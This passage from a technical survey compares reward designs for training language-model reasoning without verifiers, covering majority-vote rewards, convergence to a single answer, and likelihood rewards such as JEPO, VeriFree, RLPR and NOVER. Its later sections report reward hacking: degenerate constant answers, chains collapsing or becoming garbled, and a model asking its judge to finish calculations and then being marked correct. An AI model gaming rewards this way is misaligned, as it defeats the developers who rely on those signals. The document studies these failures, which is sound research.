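Suppose A, B and C again have five, three and two votes, with entropies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing the votes by the entropies gives 10, 10 and 5, so $\hat p$ is 0.4 for A and B and 0.2 for C. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bonus brings the rewards to about 0.53, 0.65 and 0.44, so B has the highest reward even though A has the most votes. DARE can therefore overturn a majority, which the plain vote share cannot do.

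On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE scored 19.8% on AIME 2024 and 50.2% on AMC, compared with 15.8% and 47.3% for TTRL. On Qwen3-1.7B, the gains over TTRL were 2.3 and 2.8 points. The certainty-weighted vote share accounts for little of this improvement. With that share alone, without the bonus or the threshold, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.6% on AIME 2024, which is 0.8 points above TTRL, or about a quarter of one question, and 48.0% on AMC, which is 0.7 points above.

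Du and colleagues also argue for graded rewards on theoretical grounds. They prove that the majority reward carries no more information about correctness than the completions do, and usually less. The same inequality holds for any reward computed from the completions, including their graded reward. They also assume that more probable answers are more likely to be correct. Majority voting relies on the same assumption. A graded reward keeps more detail about the probabilities the model assigns to answers, but this helps only if the assumption holds.

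### The objective behind the vote share

In a large group, a completion with answer $a$ earns a reward close to $p_a$, and the policy produces such a completion with probability $p_a$. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_a p_a \cdot p_a = \sum_a p_a^2 .$$

For answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected reward $\sum_a p_a^2$ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. In a group of $G$ completions, each completion's own vote also counts towards its reward, which changes the expected reward to $1/G + (1 - 1/G)\sum_a p_a^2$. This shifts and rescales the objective but does not move its maximum.

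The sum of the squared answer probabilities is the probability that two independent completions give the same answer. *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) proposes maximising a similar quantity, the probability that two samples are identical, as the principle behind TTRL's vote. It compares whole completions, so two different derivations of the same answer don't count as a match. He and colleagues therefore list it among the certainty rewards.

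To see which answers gain, imagine a model with one adjustable number, or *logit*, $z_a$ for each answer, where $p_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage:

$$p_a\,(r_a - \bar r) = p_a\Bigl(p_a - \sum_b p_b^2\Bigr).$$

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.38) = +0.06 for A, 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.38) = −0.024 for B, and 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.38) = −0.036 for C. Differentiating the sum of squares gives twice these values, because the policy gradient treats the rewards as fixed although they depend on the policy. The direction is the same, so training on vote shares increases the sum of squares.

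Zhang and colleagues describe their method as minimising *semantic entropy*, which is the Shannon entropy of the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a .$$

Strictly, minimising the entropy $H$ of the model's answers would require rewarding each completion with the logarithm of its answer's vote share, $p_a$, since the expected value of $\log p_a$ is $-H$. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) derives a family of logarithmic rewards, in which a completion earns the log-probability of its answer under some target distribution. If the target is the model's current distribution of answers, the reward minimises entropy. Other targets serve other aims. For example, maximising entropy, which makes the model's answers more diverse, requires a target that favours rare answers.

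The table compares the pushes on the three logits.

| Answer | Probability | Majority reward | Vote share | Log of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.060 | +0.168 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.024 | −0.052 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.036 | −0.116 |

The learning rate and GRPO's division by the standard deviation both rescale these numbers, so only the proportions within a column matter. The majority reward pushes hardest against the runner-up, while the vote-share reward and entropy minimisation push hardest against the least common answer. Entropy minimisation puts slightly more of the downward push on C than the vote-share reward does. Both reach their optimum when one answer has all the probability, where the sum of squares is 1 and the entropy is 0.

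Under the vote share, a runner-up can gain for a while. Suppose A has a probability of 0.35, B has 0.30, and seven other answers have 0.05 each. An answer gains if its probability is above the sum of squares, which is 0.23 here, so the push is +0.042 on A and +0.021 on B. The majority reward would push B down by 0.105. If B is correct, the vote share helps it at first, but A gains faster, and B begins to fall once the sum of squares passes its probability. The sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability, so the leading answer always gains on every rival. On average, then, the vote share slows a wrong answer that starts in the lead from taking over, but doesn't prevent it.

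A real language model has no separate logit for each answer. Its parameters affect many answers and many prompts at once, so these calculations describe how the reward pushes the model on one prompt, not exactly how training proceeds.

### One step towards the majority

With a KL penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the rewarded completions by $e^{1/\beta}$. Under the majority reward, a majority answer that starts with probability $p$ therefore ends with

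$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the majority answer A rises from 0.5 to 1.359/(1.359 + 0.5) = 0.73. B drops from 0.3 to 0.16 and C from 0.2 to 0.11, keeping their 3 to 2 ratio. Different lines of reasoning that reach A also keep their relative probabilities, because they all receive the same reward.

Using the vote share as the reward changes the probabilities less for the same $\beta$. It multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{p_a/\beta}$ before rescaling, which gives the three answers probabilities of 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17. B's probability now rises slightly relative to C's, because B had more votes.

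If each new step uses the latest policy as its reference, the majority's odds against everything else grow by another factor of $e$ each time, and its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88, then to 0.95 and 0.98. If the reference remains the starting model and the same answer keeps winning, the optimum stays at 0.73 however long training continues. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, this optimum is indistinguishable from 1.

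### Convergence to a single answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. He and colleagues give a more detailed theorem, using the current policy as the reference at each step. In their version $\beta$ therefore behaves more like a step size than a tie to the starting model. They make two assumptions:

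- The majority answer is the same at every step as it was at the first.
- Each update increases the probability of that answer.

They conclude that, under these conditions, the majority answer's probability converges to 1. The final policy is the starting policy restricted to completions that reach the initial majority answer. The gap between the majority answer's probability and 1 shrinks geometrically, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step if each update reaches the optimum. For $\beta = 1$, each step would eventually remove about 63% of the gap.

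The second assumption is too weak as stated. A probability could rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, increasing every time but never passing 0.7. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Real updates cover only part of that distance, so convergence is slower than the quoted rate. If each update covers a tenth of the distance and $\beta = 1$, the gap eventually shrinks by about 6% per step.

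He et al. checked both assumptions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 completions per step. The most common answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. That share started at only 6.6%, 11.3%, 12.7% and 15.1% on the four problems, and after 50 steps it was between 98.5% and 99.8% on all of them.

The assumption of a stable majority is the one most likely to fail, because He and colleagues normally train with eight completions per prompt, not 1,024. In a group of eight, an answer with a probability of 6.6% would receive about half a vote on average, and any answer that happened to appear twice could beat it. The majority is unstable at this size even in the clearer case where answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins outright in 59% of groups of eight and ties for first in 17%, while B or C wins in 24%. With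 64 completions, B or C wins only about 3% of the time.

An occasional lost vote need not change the final outcome, since a single update moves the policy only a little, but a run of lost votes early in training could. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, bounds this risk for an answer that starts with more than half the probability. If the answer has a chance $b$ of failing to win more than half the votes in the first round, it wins in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $(1-b)^T$, because each win makes the next one more likely. With 64 completions and 80 rounds, this lower bound is above 99.99% for a starting probability of 0.8 but below 1% for a starting probability of 0.6. The true chance at 0.6 may be much higher, but the bound does not rule out frequent failure when votes are close.

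The theorem covers the majority reward. For most other rewards computed from the model's own outputs, He and colleagues only sketch a proof that the reward sharpens the policy in the same way, concentrating it on answers it already favoured. Their single-problem experiments are relevant to this extension because they used a certainty reward, the average log-probability of a completion's tokens, instead of a vote. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight completions each, and checked whether the model's greedy answer was right.

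On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, and the model became more confident in both right and wrong answers. On two problems, the answer went from wrong to right. The completion with the highest reward was usually right on these, so training pulled the model towards it. On the remaining problem, the answer went from right to wrong, and the highest-reward completion alternated between the two.

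He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-reward completion was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. All six copies learned to solve the two test problems, which they had not trained on. Both test problems had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was already known to reach the correct answers when it became more confident. The result shows that sharpening on one prompt can spread to others, but it is weak evidence of how often that helps, because there were only two test problems and both were selected.

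Zhang and colleagues' tests with many attempts per problem also fit the idea of sharpening. Their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more likely than the untrained model to solve a problem at least once in 16 or 32 attempts. With many more attempts, the untrained model caught up and sometimes did better. Training using GRPO with true answers produced the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to training on agreement.

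### A wrong favourite and an unlucky vote

A vote can produce a wrong pseudo-label in two ways. The policy's most probable answer may itself be wrong, or the policy may favour the right answer and a small sample may happen to favour another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. Call the policy's most probable answer the *population majority*, since it would win a vote with unlimited completions. Let $B$ be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ completions disagrees with it. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

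$$U_m = B + (1 - 2B)\,V_m .$$

When the population majority is right, the probability of a wrong label is $V_m$, the chance that the sampled vote differs from that majority. When the population majority is wrong, the probability is $1 - V_m$, because only a vote that differs from it can give the right label. Wang and colleagues show that $V_m$ is at most $e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$, where $\rho$ is the probability that a single completion is correct. Sampling variation therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero as the group grows, while $B$ stays the same.

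The table gives exact probabilities for two prompts, with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 per completion. The group sizes are odd to avoid ties.

| Completions | Vote disagrees with the population majority | Wrong label at accuracy 0.6 | Wrong label at accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 17 | 19.9% | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| 33 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 87.9% |
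| 65 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Increasing the number of completions from nine to 65 cuts the error on the first prompt from 27% to 5% but raises it on the second from 73% to 95%. If a benchmark had equal numbers of both kinds, half the labels would be wrong on average at every group size. Larger groups would only make the same prompts receive wrong labels more consistently. More generally, as the number of completions grows, the average error approaches the share of prompts whose population majority is wrong.

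When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 completions per question, larger groups made both the pseudo-labels and the accuracy steadier, as the formula predicts. In a run on AIME 2025 with a weaker model, almost all the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell to zero while the share of completions that agreed with the majority approached 100%. A developer who saw only the votes would have thought the model was steadily improving. Without outside information, a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer, so the training method that Wang and colleagues base on this analysis targets only the sampling error.

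Most maths questions have many possible answers, so the threshold of one half does not apply. A correct answer can win the vote with 30% of the probability if the rest is scattered, but can lose with 45% if a single wrong answer has 50%. The outcome depends on the *margin*, the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the next. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that a vote among $K$ completions picks the most probable of $N$ answers with probability at least $1 - (N-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. The bound is loose for small groups. With answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and 64 completions, it guarantees only 44%, although the true figure is about 97%.

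Close votes are unreliable even at TTRL's group size. If 20 of 64 completions answer 204 and 14 answer 113, and these shares match the true probabilities, then 113 would beat 204 in roughly one in eight new groups. In those groups, completions answering 113 would get positive advantages and those answering 204 would get negative ones. These reversals partly cancel over many steps, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, nearly every update reinforces it.

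### One answer for every prompt

The arguments so far take one prompt at a time. Training averages the reward over many prompts, and for the vote share the full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_a p(a \mid x)^2\Bigr].$$

The agreement reward has a maximum of 1, and any policy that always gives the same answer to the same prompt reaches it. Each of the 30 answers on AIME 2024 is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there are $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ ways to assign one answer to each question. All of them earn the full reward, although only one is entirely correct. The others include the 1,000 policies that give the same number, such as 7, to every question. The same policies maximise the majority reward, since every completion matches its group's majority.

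An agreement reward gives a model that always answers 7 the same score as a model that solves every problem, whereas the gold reward credits the first model only on questions whose answer is 7. Once a model always gives the same answer, all the advantages are zero, so the reward provides no training signal to change it.

In the convergence theorem, each prompt converges to its own initial majority answer, so the theorem doesn't predict this outcome. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes the answer 7 more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. Giving a fixed answer also requires no reasoning, whereas answering a hard question consistently by solving it requires the ability to do so. Zhang and colleagues recognise that their objective may permit trivial solutions, and they skip prompts whose semantic entropy is very low or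 very high. This prevents further training on prompts where the model's answers already agree. But the filter depends only on how the completions are spread over clusters, so it can't detect whether the largest cluster is correct.

A KL penalty does distinguish between these policies, but not by correctness. Moving all the probability to an answer that started with probability $q$ incurs a penalty of at least $\beta \log(1/q)$. If 7 started with a probability of 0.001 on some question, the minimum penalty for always answering 7 is 6.9$\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$ this is about 0.007, so always answering 7 can score 0.993 on that question. The starting policy, with a majority of 0.5 and no penalty, scores 0.5 under the majority reward. Always giving the initial majority answer has a minimum penalty of 0.69$\beta$, which is the smallest for any single answer at any value of $\beta$. If that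 answer is wrong and the correct one started at 0.3, always giving the correct answer has a larger minimum penalty of 1.2$\beta$.

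## Scoring a known answer across several reasoning samples

A reference answer supplies the outside information that agreement rewards lack, but a program may still be unable to tell whether a completion matches it. *AutoVerifier* (2026) lists formulas, sequences and multi-part answers among the hard cases.

Likelihood rewards avoid the comparison by measuring the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. This takes only one pass through the model, with the reference appended to the reasoning.

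### The reasoning chain as a hidden variable

Split each completion into a reasoning chain $c$ and a final answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the reference answer. Many chains can lead to the reference, so the probability that the model produces it is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\,].$$

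The training data contain the question and the answer but not the reasoning that connects them, so statisticians would call the reasoning a *hidden variable*. Tang and colleagues' algorithm, JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimisation), aims to raise the logarithm of $p$, the probability that the model reaches the reference answer. If only the exact reference text counted as correct, $p$ would be the model's expected reward, and its logarithm would have the same optimum. But the logarithm changes how much each prompt counts. Its gradient, $\nabla p / p$, is 100 times the plain gradient $\nabla p$ for a prompt where the model reaches the reference 1% of the time, and twice the plain gradient where it does so half the time.

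Nobody can add up every possible chain, and the logarithm of an average over a few sampled chains is too low on average. Tang and colleagues therefore maximise a quantity that they can estimate without bias. By Jensen's inequality, the average of some logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,[\,\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\,] \;\le\; \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x).$$

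Suppose the model writes one of two chains for a question, each half the time, and the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one chain and 0.1 after the other. The total probability of the reference answer is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is (−0.11 − 2.30)/2 = −1.20. The gap of 0.51 is the KL divergence between the distribution of chains the model writes (50% and 50%) and the distribution of chains among samples that end in the reference answer (90% and 10%). The gap is zero only if every chain gives the reference answer the same probability.

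The single-sample bound is very sensitive to bad chains. If the weaker chain gave the reference answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the true value would fall only from −0.69 to −0.80, but the bound would fall from −1.20 to −3.51.

### A tighter bound from several chains

JEPO's main version samples $n$ chains and averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{c_1,\dots,c_n}\!\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c_i)\right].$$

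With $n = 1$ this is the previous bound. It never falls as $n$ grows, and under mild conditions it approaches the true log-probability. In the example, two samples may both be the good chain, both be the bad chain, or be one of each. Averaging over these cases gives a two-sample bound of −0.95. Four samples give −0.80 and eight give −0.74, compared with the true value of −0.69.

The usual way to tighten such a bound is to train a second model that predicts the reasoning chain from the answer. Tang and colleagues use more samples instead, because a second large model would take a lot of compute.

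### The credit each chain receives

Differentiating the single-sample bound gives two terms, because the parameters affect both which chains the model writes and how probable the reference is after each one:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\bigr].$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. The second is supervised learning, which trains the model to write the reference answer after the reasoning it sampled.

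For the $n$-sample bound, write $p_i$ for the probability that chain $c_i$ gives the reference. Without a baseline, every chain in the group would receive the same reward, $\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_j p_j$. In a group containing both example chains, each would receive −0.69, and the difference between them would emerge only over many groups. Tang and colleagues subtract the same quantity computed without the chain in question:

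$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p_j \;-\; \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j .$$

A chain's credit is now how much it raised or lowered the group's result. The good chain receives −0.69 − (−2.30) = +1.61 and the bad one −0.69 − (−0.11) = −0.59. The single-sample version would give them +2.20 and −2.20 if it used the other chain's logarithm as the baseline. Like the average reward in an ordinary advantage, this baseline makes the gradient less noisy. It adds no bias, because the model samples the other chains independently.

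The gradient of the supervised term also changes, becoming a weighted average over the chains in which chain $i$ has weight $p_i / \sum_j p_j$. The good chain has weight 0.9 and the bad one 0.1, so the model mostly learns to write the reference after reasoning that already made it more likely.

### JEPO's results

Tang and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 models on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling four reasoning chains per problem. They compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that checked answers using Sympy, an algebra program that recognises equivalent expressions. On held-out problems, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well with four-sample JEPO as with Sympy rewards, although Sympy rewards gave higher accuracy on the training problems. At 70 billion parameters, JEPO reached about 70% accuracy on held-out problems, modestly better than the Sympy baseline with roughly the same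 amount of computation.

The JEPO experiments also compared groups of one, two, four and eight chains. Larger groups improved training accuracy more for the same distance from the starting policy, which is consistent with the theory. In one run, training accuracy eventually fell slightly. JEPO raises the probability of one exact text, but Sympy accepts any equivalent expression, so the training objective can improve while accuracy falls.

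The second dataset had about 22,000 mathematics questions, and Sympy could not check at least 40% of the answers. Training on Sympy rewards raised the 70-billion-parameter model's Sympy score slightly faster than JEPO did. Tang and colleagues then had a language model judge the answers that Sympy rejected. On this combined measure, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the questions that Sympy could not check. A hybrid that used Sympy rewards when at least one completion passed, and JEPO when none did, roughly matched the better method on each measure.

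Tang and colleagues had no verifier for proofs, so they compared JEPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the reference proof directly after the question. The dataset contained 58,088 proofs after cleaning. At both model sizes, JEPO gave held-out reference proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and its final likelihood was also higher. However, each pass takes more compute with JEPO because the model writes four reasoning chains per proof. The researchers did not grade any proofs that the models wrote, so the result shows that JEPO made the models better at predicting reference proofs, but not whether it made them better at writing their own.

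The supervised term mattered much more for proofs than for short answers. On MATH, a weight of 0.01 or less worked best, because larger weights led the model to memorise the answer regardless of the chain. On proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best, and without the term the likelihood levelled off at a worse value. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain for a short problem practically contains the answer, while a chain for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the full proof.

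### Rewarding probabilities instead of their logarithm

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the logarithm. Its method, VeriFree, rewards each chain with $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$, the probability that the model gives the reference answer after that chain. If only the exact reference text is correct, this has the same expected gradient as an exact-match verifier but less variance. For example, if the reference has a probability of 0.9 after a chain, VeriFree's reward is always 0.9, while a verifier's would be 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, depending on which answer the model sampled.

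The VeriFree paper trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared its method with training that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers. VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with the judge model raised it to 65.9%. For the two smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

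Zhou and colleagues criticise the supervised term in JEPO's gradient. If a chain concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference is 6, the term still trains the model to write 6 after that chain, which teaches it to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the term by the reference's probability, so such a chain has almost no effect. The criticism applies fully to JEPO's single-sample bound but only partly to the $n$-sample bound, which gives such a chain little weight if another chain in the group did better. But JEPO's weights always sum to 1, so the model still learns the reference at full strength even when every chain in the group is bad.

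*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rewards the average probability of the reference tokens rather than their product. It then subtracts the reference's score without any reasoning and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *NOVER* (2025) uses the reference's perplexity, which is lower when its tokens are more probable, and rewards reasoning chains by their rank within the group. For questions with one correct answer, it rewards only the best chain.

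Yu and colleagues motivate their average with an example in which two reasoning chains give the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The table compares how the methods would score these two chains.

| Method | Reward for a chain | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPO, one sample | Log-probability of the reference | −5.07 | −3.46 |
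| JEPO, two samples | Change in the group's log average | −0.51 | +1.10 |
| VeriFree | Probability of the reference | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| RLPR | Average token probability, before subtraction | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| NOVER | Rank by perplexity, for chains of equal length | 0.5 | 1 |

VeriFree scores the second chain five times as high as the first because of a small difference in one token's probability, which might only reflect a choice between synonyms. RLPR's average scores them almost equally, but it also penalizes a serious error too little when a 20-token answer's correctness depends on one token. A chain that gets only that token wrong loses at most 0.05.

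The methods also train different parts of the completion. JEPO and VeriFree train the model to write the reference. RLPR and NOVER compute the reward from the chain and the reference but reinforce the answer that the model sampled, so they can make a wrong answer more likely when it follows a good chain. NOVER is also at a disadvantage when the model rarely produces the right kind of answer. On a dialogue test that includes questions with false premises, which the model should decline to answer, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.4% after training with NOVER and 29.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which showed it examples of declining.

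Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions. The model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards and 49.4% for their rerun of VeriFree. Subtracting the no-reasoning score added 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems. *NOVER* treats a similar subtraction as redundant, because the subtracted score is the same for every chain in a group and so cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In RLPR, the subtracted score does not fully cancel, because all chains that do worse than no reasoning receive the same reward of 0.

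### Correct answers in different words

A reward based on one reference text can undervalue a correct chain that leads to a different wording of the answer. Suppose the reference is 8/5 and a chain leaves half its probability on 8/5 and half on 1.6. VeriFree gives it a reward of 0.5. This does little harm if every chain for the question splits its probability in the same way. VeriFree's advantages shrink by half, and JEPO's don't change, because the same log 0.5 appears in both the reward and the baseline. The harm is greater when correct chains differ, because one that works in decimals may almost always lead to 1.6 and receive almost no reward from VeriFree.

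Tang and colleagues recognise that the proper target would be the total probability of all equivalent answers, not only the reference, but there is generally no way to list them all. In their second experiment, training on Sympy rewards made the model more accurate without making the reference texts more likely. Zhou and colleagues tested how much relying on a single reference matters by giving a small model several equivalent references for each maths problem, and accuracy improved only slightly. The effect could be larger for answers in prose, though, because short mathematical answers have few natural forms.

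Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give credit to reworded answers by comparing them across all the sampled chains. They reward an answer $a$ with

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c_j)},$$

which is the average probability of the reference, with most weight on the chains that make $a$ likely. An answer scores well if the reasoning that produces it also tends to produce the reference.

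One of the paper's examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Suppose one reasoning chain assigns a probability of 0.6 to "No", 0.3 to a full sentence with the same meaning, and 0.1 to "Yes". A second chain assigns them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The rewards are then 0.53 for "No", 0.48 for the sentence and 0.16 for "Yes", whereas an exact-match verifier would give 1, 0 and 0.

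Xiao and colleagues prove that this reward, averaged over the model's answers, equals the probability of an exact match. The gradients can still differ, because training treats the reward as a fixed number. If every chain gave the same probabilities to the three answers, all would earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing. The reward can also give credit for wrong answers. On a counting problem whose answer is 14, the model's answer of 13 earned 0.313, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its closeness to 14.

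They trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Matching rules | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Judge model | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Comparison across chains | 48.7 | 52.3 |

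Using more chains to compute the reward helped here too. For the smaller model, accuracy rose from 46.4% with one chain to 47.7% with two and 48.7% with 16, while training time grew from 47 to 67 hours. VeriFree did worse than exact matching, although in theory the two have the same objective. Zhou and colleagues had kept only references shorter than seven tokens, while Xiao and colleagues chose questions by subject and difficulty, so longer references may explain the gap.

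Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether a high probability for the reference answer indicates a correct response. They had human annotators label eight responses to each of 100 prompts, half of them mathematical, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one for the same prompt. On the general prompts, matching rules did so 61% of the time and a trained judge model 69%, compared with 50% by chance. The average probability of the reference answer's tokens beat the judge by at least 20% on general prompts and 2% on mathematics.

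### Short answers and long references

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards under the same conditions, with four chains per question. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first two columns give percentage accuracy on MATH, with greedy decoding and with random sampling. The last two come from separate training on proofs and give the average log-probability per token of held-out reference proofs (higher is better) and the chain length in tokens.

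| Training | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled | Proofs, log-probability | Proofs, chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.1 | −1.184 | 226 |
| Exact match | 53.2 | 50.3 | – | – |
| Log-probability | 51.7 | 36.4 | −1.017 | 5 |
| JEPO | 54.0 | 42.6 | −1.022 | 14 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 54.6 | 48.8 | −1.186 | 225 |
| Average token probability | 53.5 | 42.4 | −1.022 | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3 | 12.0 | −1.017 | 5 |

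On MATH, all the rewards did about equally well with greedy decoding, but the logarithmic rewards did much worse with random sampling. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that they penalise confident errors heavily, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

A calculation shows why several samples may reduce this effect. Suppose one kind of chain keeps four answers open and always gives the reference a probability of 0.25, for a log-probability of −1.39. Another commits to one answer, giving the reference 0.9 in 40% of cases and 0.001 in the rest. Committing gives the correct answer more often (36% versus 25%), but its single-sample bound is only −4.19. That bound rises to −1.75 with four samples and −1.20 with eight, so committing starts to score higher somewhere between four and eight samples. JEPO's sampled accuracy in the table does lie between those of the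 log-probability reward and VeriFree, although it varied by several points between two runs.

VeriFree learned nothing on proofs. If a reference has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its total probability is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Raising each token's probability to 0.81 more than triples the total, but the reward, which is this total, is still almost zero. The logarithm of the total rises from −22.3 to −21.1, which is a large enough change to train on. Averaging the token probabilities also avoids the problem. When Yu and colleagues replaced their average with the likelihood of the whole reference, without limiting reference length, accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

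With the rewards that did let models learn from proofs, the reasoning almost disappeared. Chains shrank from over 200 tokens to between 5 and 14, including formatting, and the models predicted proofs only about as well as after supervised fine-tuning. For a given question, the starting model gave the reference a higher log-probability after shorter chains, so training rewarded shorter chains from the beginning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short chains preserved the reasoning but made the references less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried first training the model to write proofs after a chain. Chains then stabilised at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

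This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that JEPO outperforms fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues used larger models and trained them about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Kwiatkowski and colleagues accept that JEPO may work on long answers with much more compute. The evidence that these rewards teach useful reasoning about proofs comes from one set of experiments, which no one has yet repeated at that scale.

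### Chains that state the answer

The model writes each chain without seeing the reference answer, so it can't copy it, but it can state a guess. If a chain ends by saying that the answer is 33, the model will then assign 33 a high probability, whether or not the earlier steps support it. When the reference is 33, a lucky guess after faulty algebra can therefore score as high as a sound derivation. A verifier that checks only the final answer has the same problem.

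Researchers could measure how much the reward depends on the reasoning steps by replacing the steps with irrelevant text, keeping the stated answer, and seeing how far the reward falls. The main experiments with these methods don't include such a test. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but they compared stages of one training run, in which both rose. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their reward and the length of a response. This suggests that simple padding doesn't raise the reward, but it doesn't show whether unsupported guesses can.

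*NOVER* gives the closest evidence of models exploiting a likelihood reward. When the reward used only the ranking and correct formatting, some runs produced ever longer and more garbled chains. In others, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a single keyword naming the problem's subject. The perplexity formula may have contributed to the long chains, because it divides the reference's average negative log-probability by a factor that grows with chain length before converting it to a perplexity. If that average is 1, a 10-token chain has a perplexity of 1.35 and a 1,000-token chain has a perplexity of 1.13, so the longer chain ranks higher even though it predicts the reference no better.

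The remedy in *NOVER* has three parts. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the perplexity, badly formatted completions get no reward, and a chain gets a bonus for each other chain in the group that is both longer and worse at predicting the reference. With all three, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps. When a trained judge supplied the reward instead, on the same kind of data, the model learned to write only the first steps of a calculation and ask the judge to finish it. The judge sometimes did so and then marked the answer correct.

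## Rewards for open-ended answers

Some open-ended requests have neither a final answer to vote on nor a reference answer. For these, developers have rewarded completions that resemble the rest of the sampled group, match an answer synthesised from the group, or beat other completions in a judge model's comparison.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. Completions A, B and C recommend butter, a folk remedy that traps heat in the skin, while D recommends cool running water. A useful reward would be highest for D.

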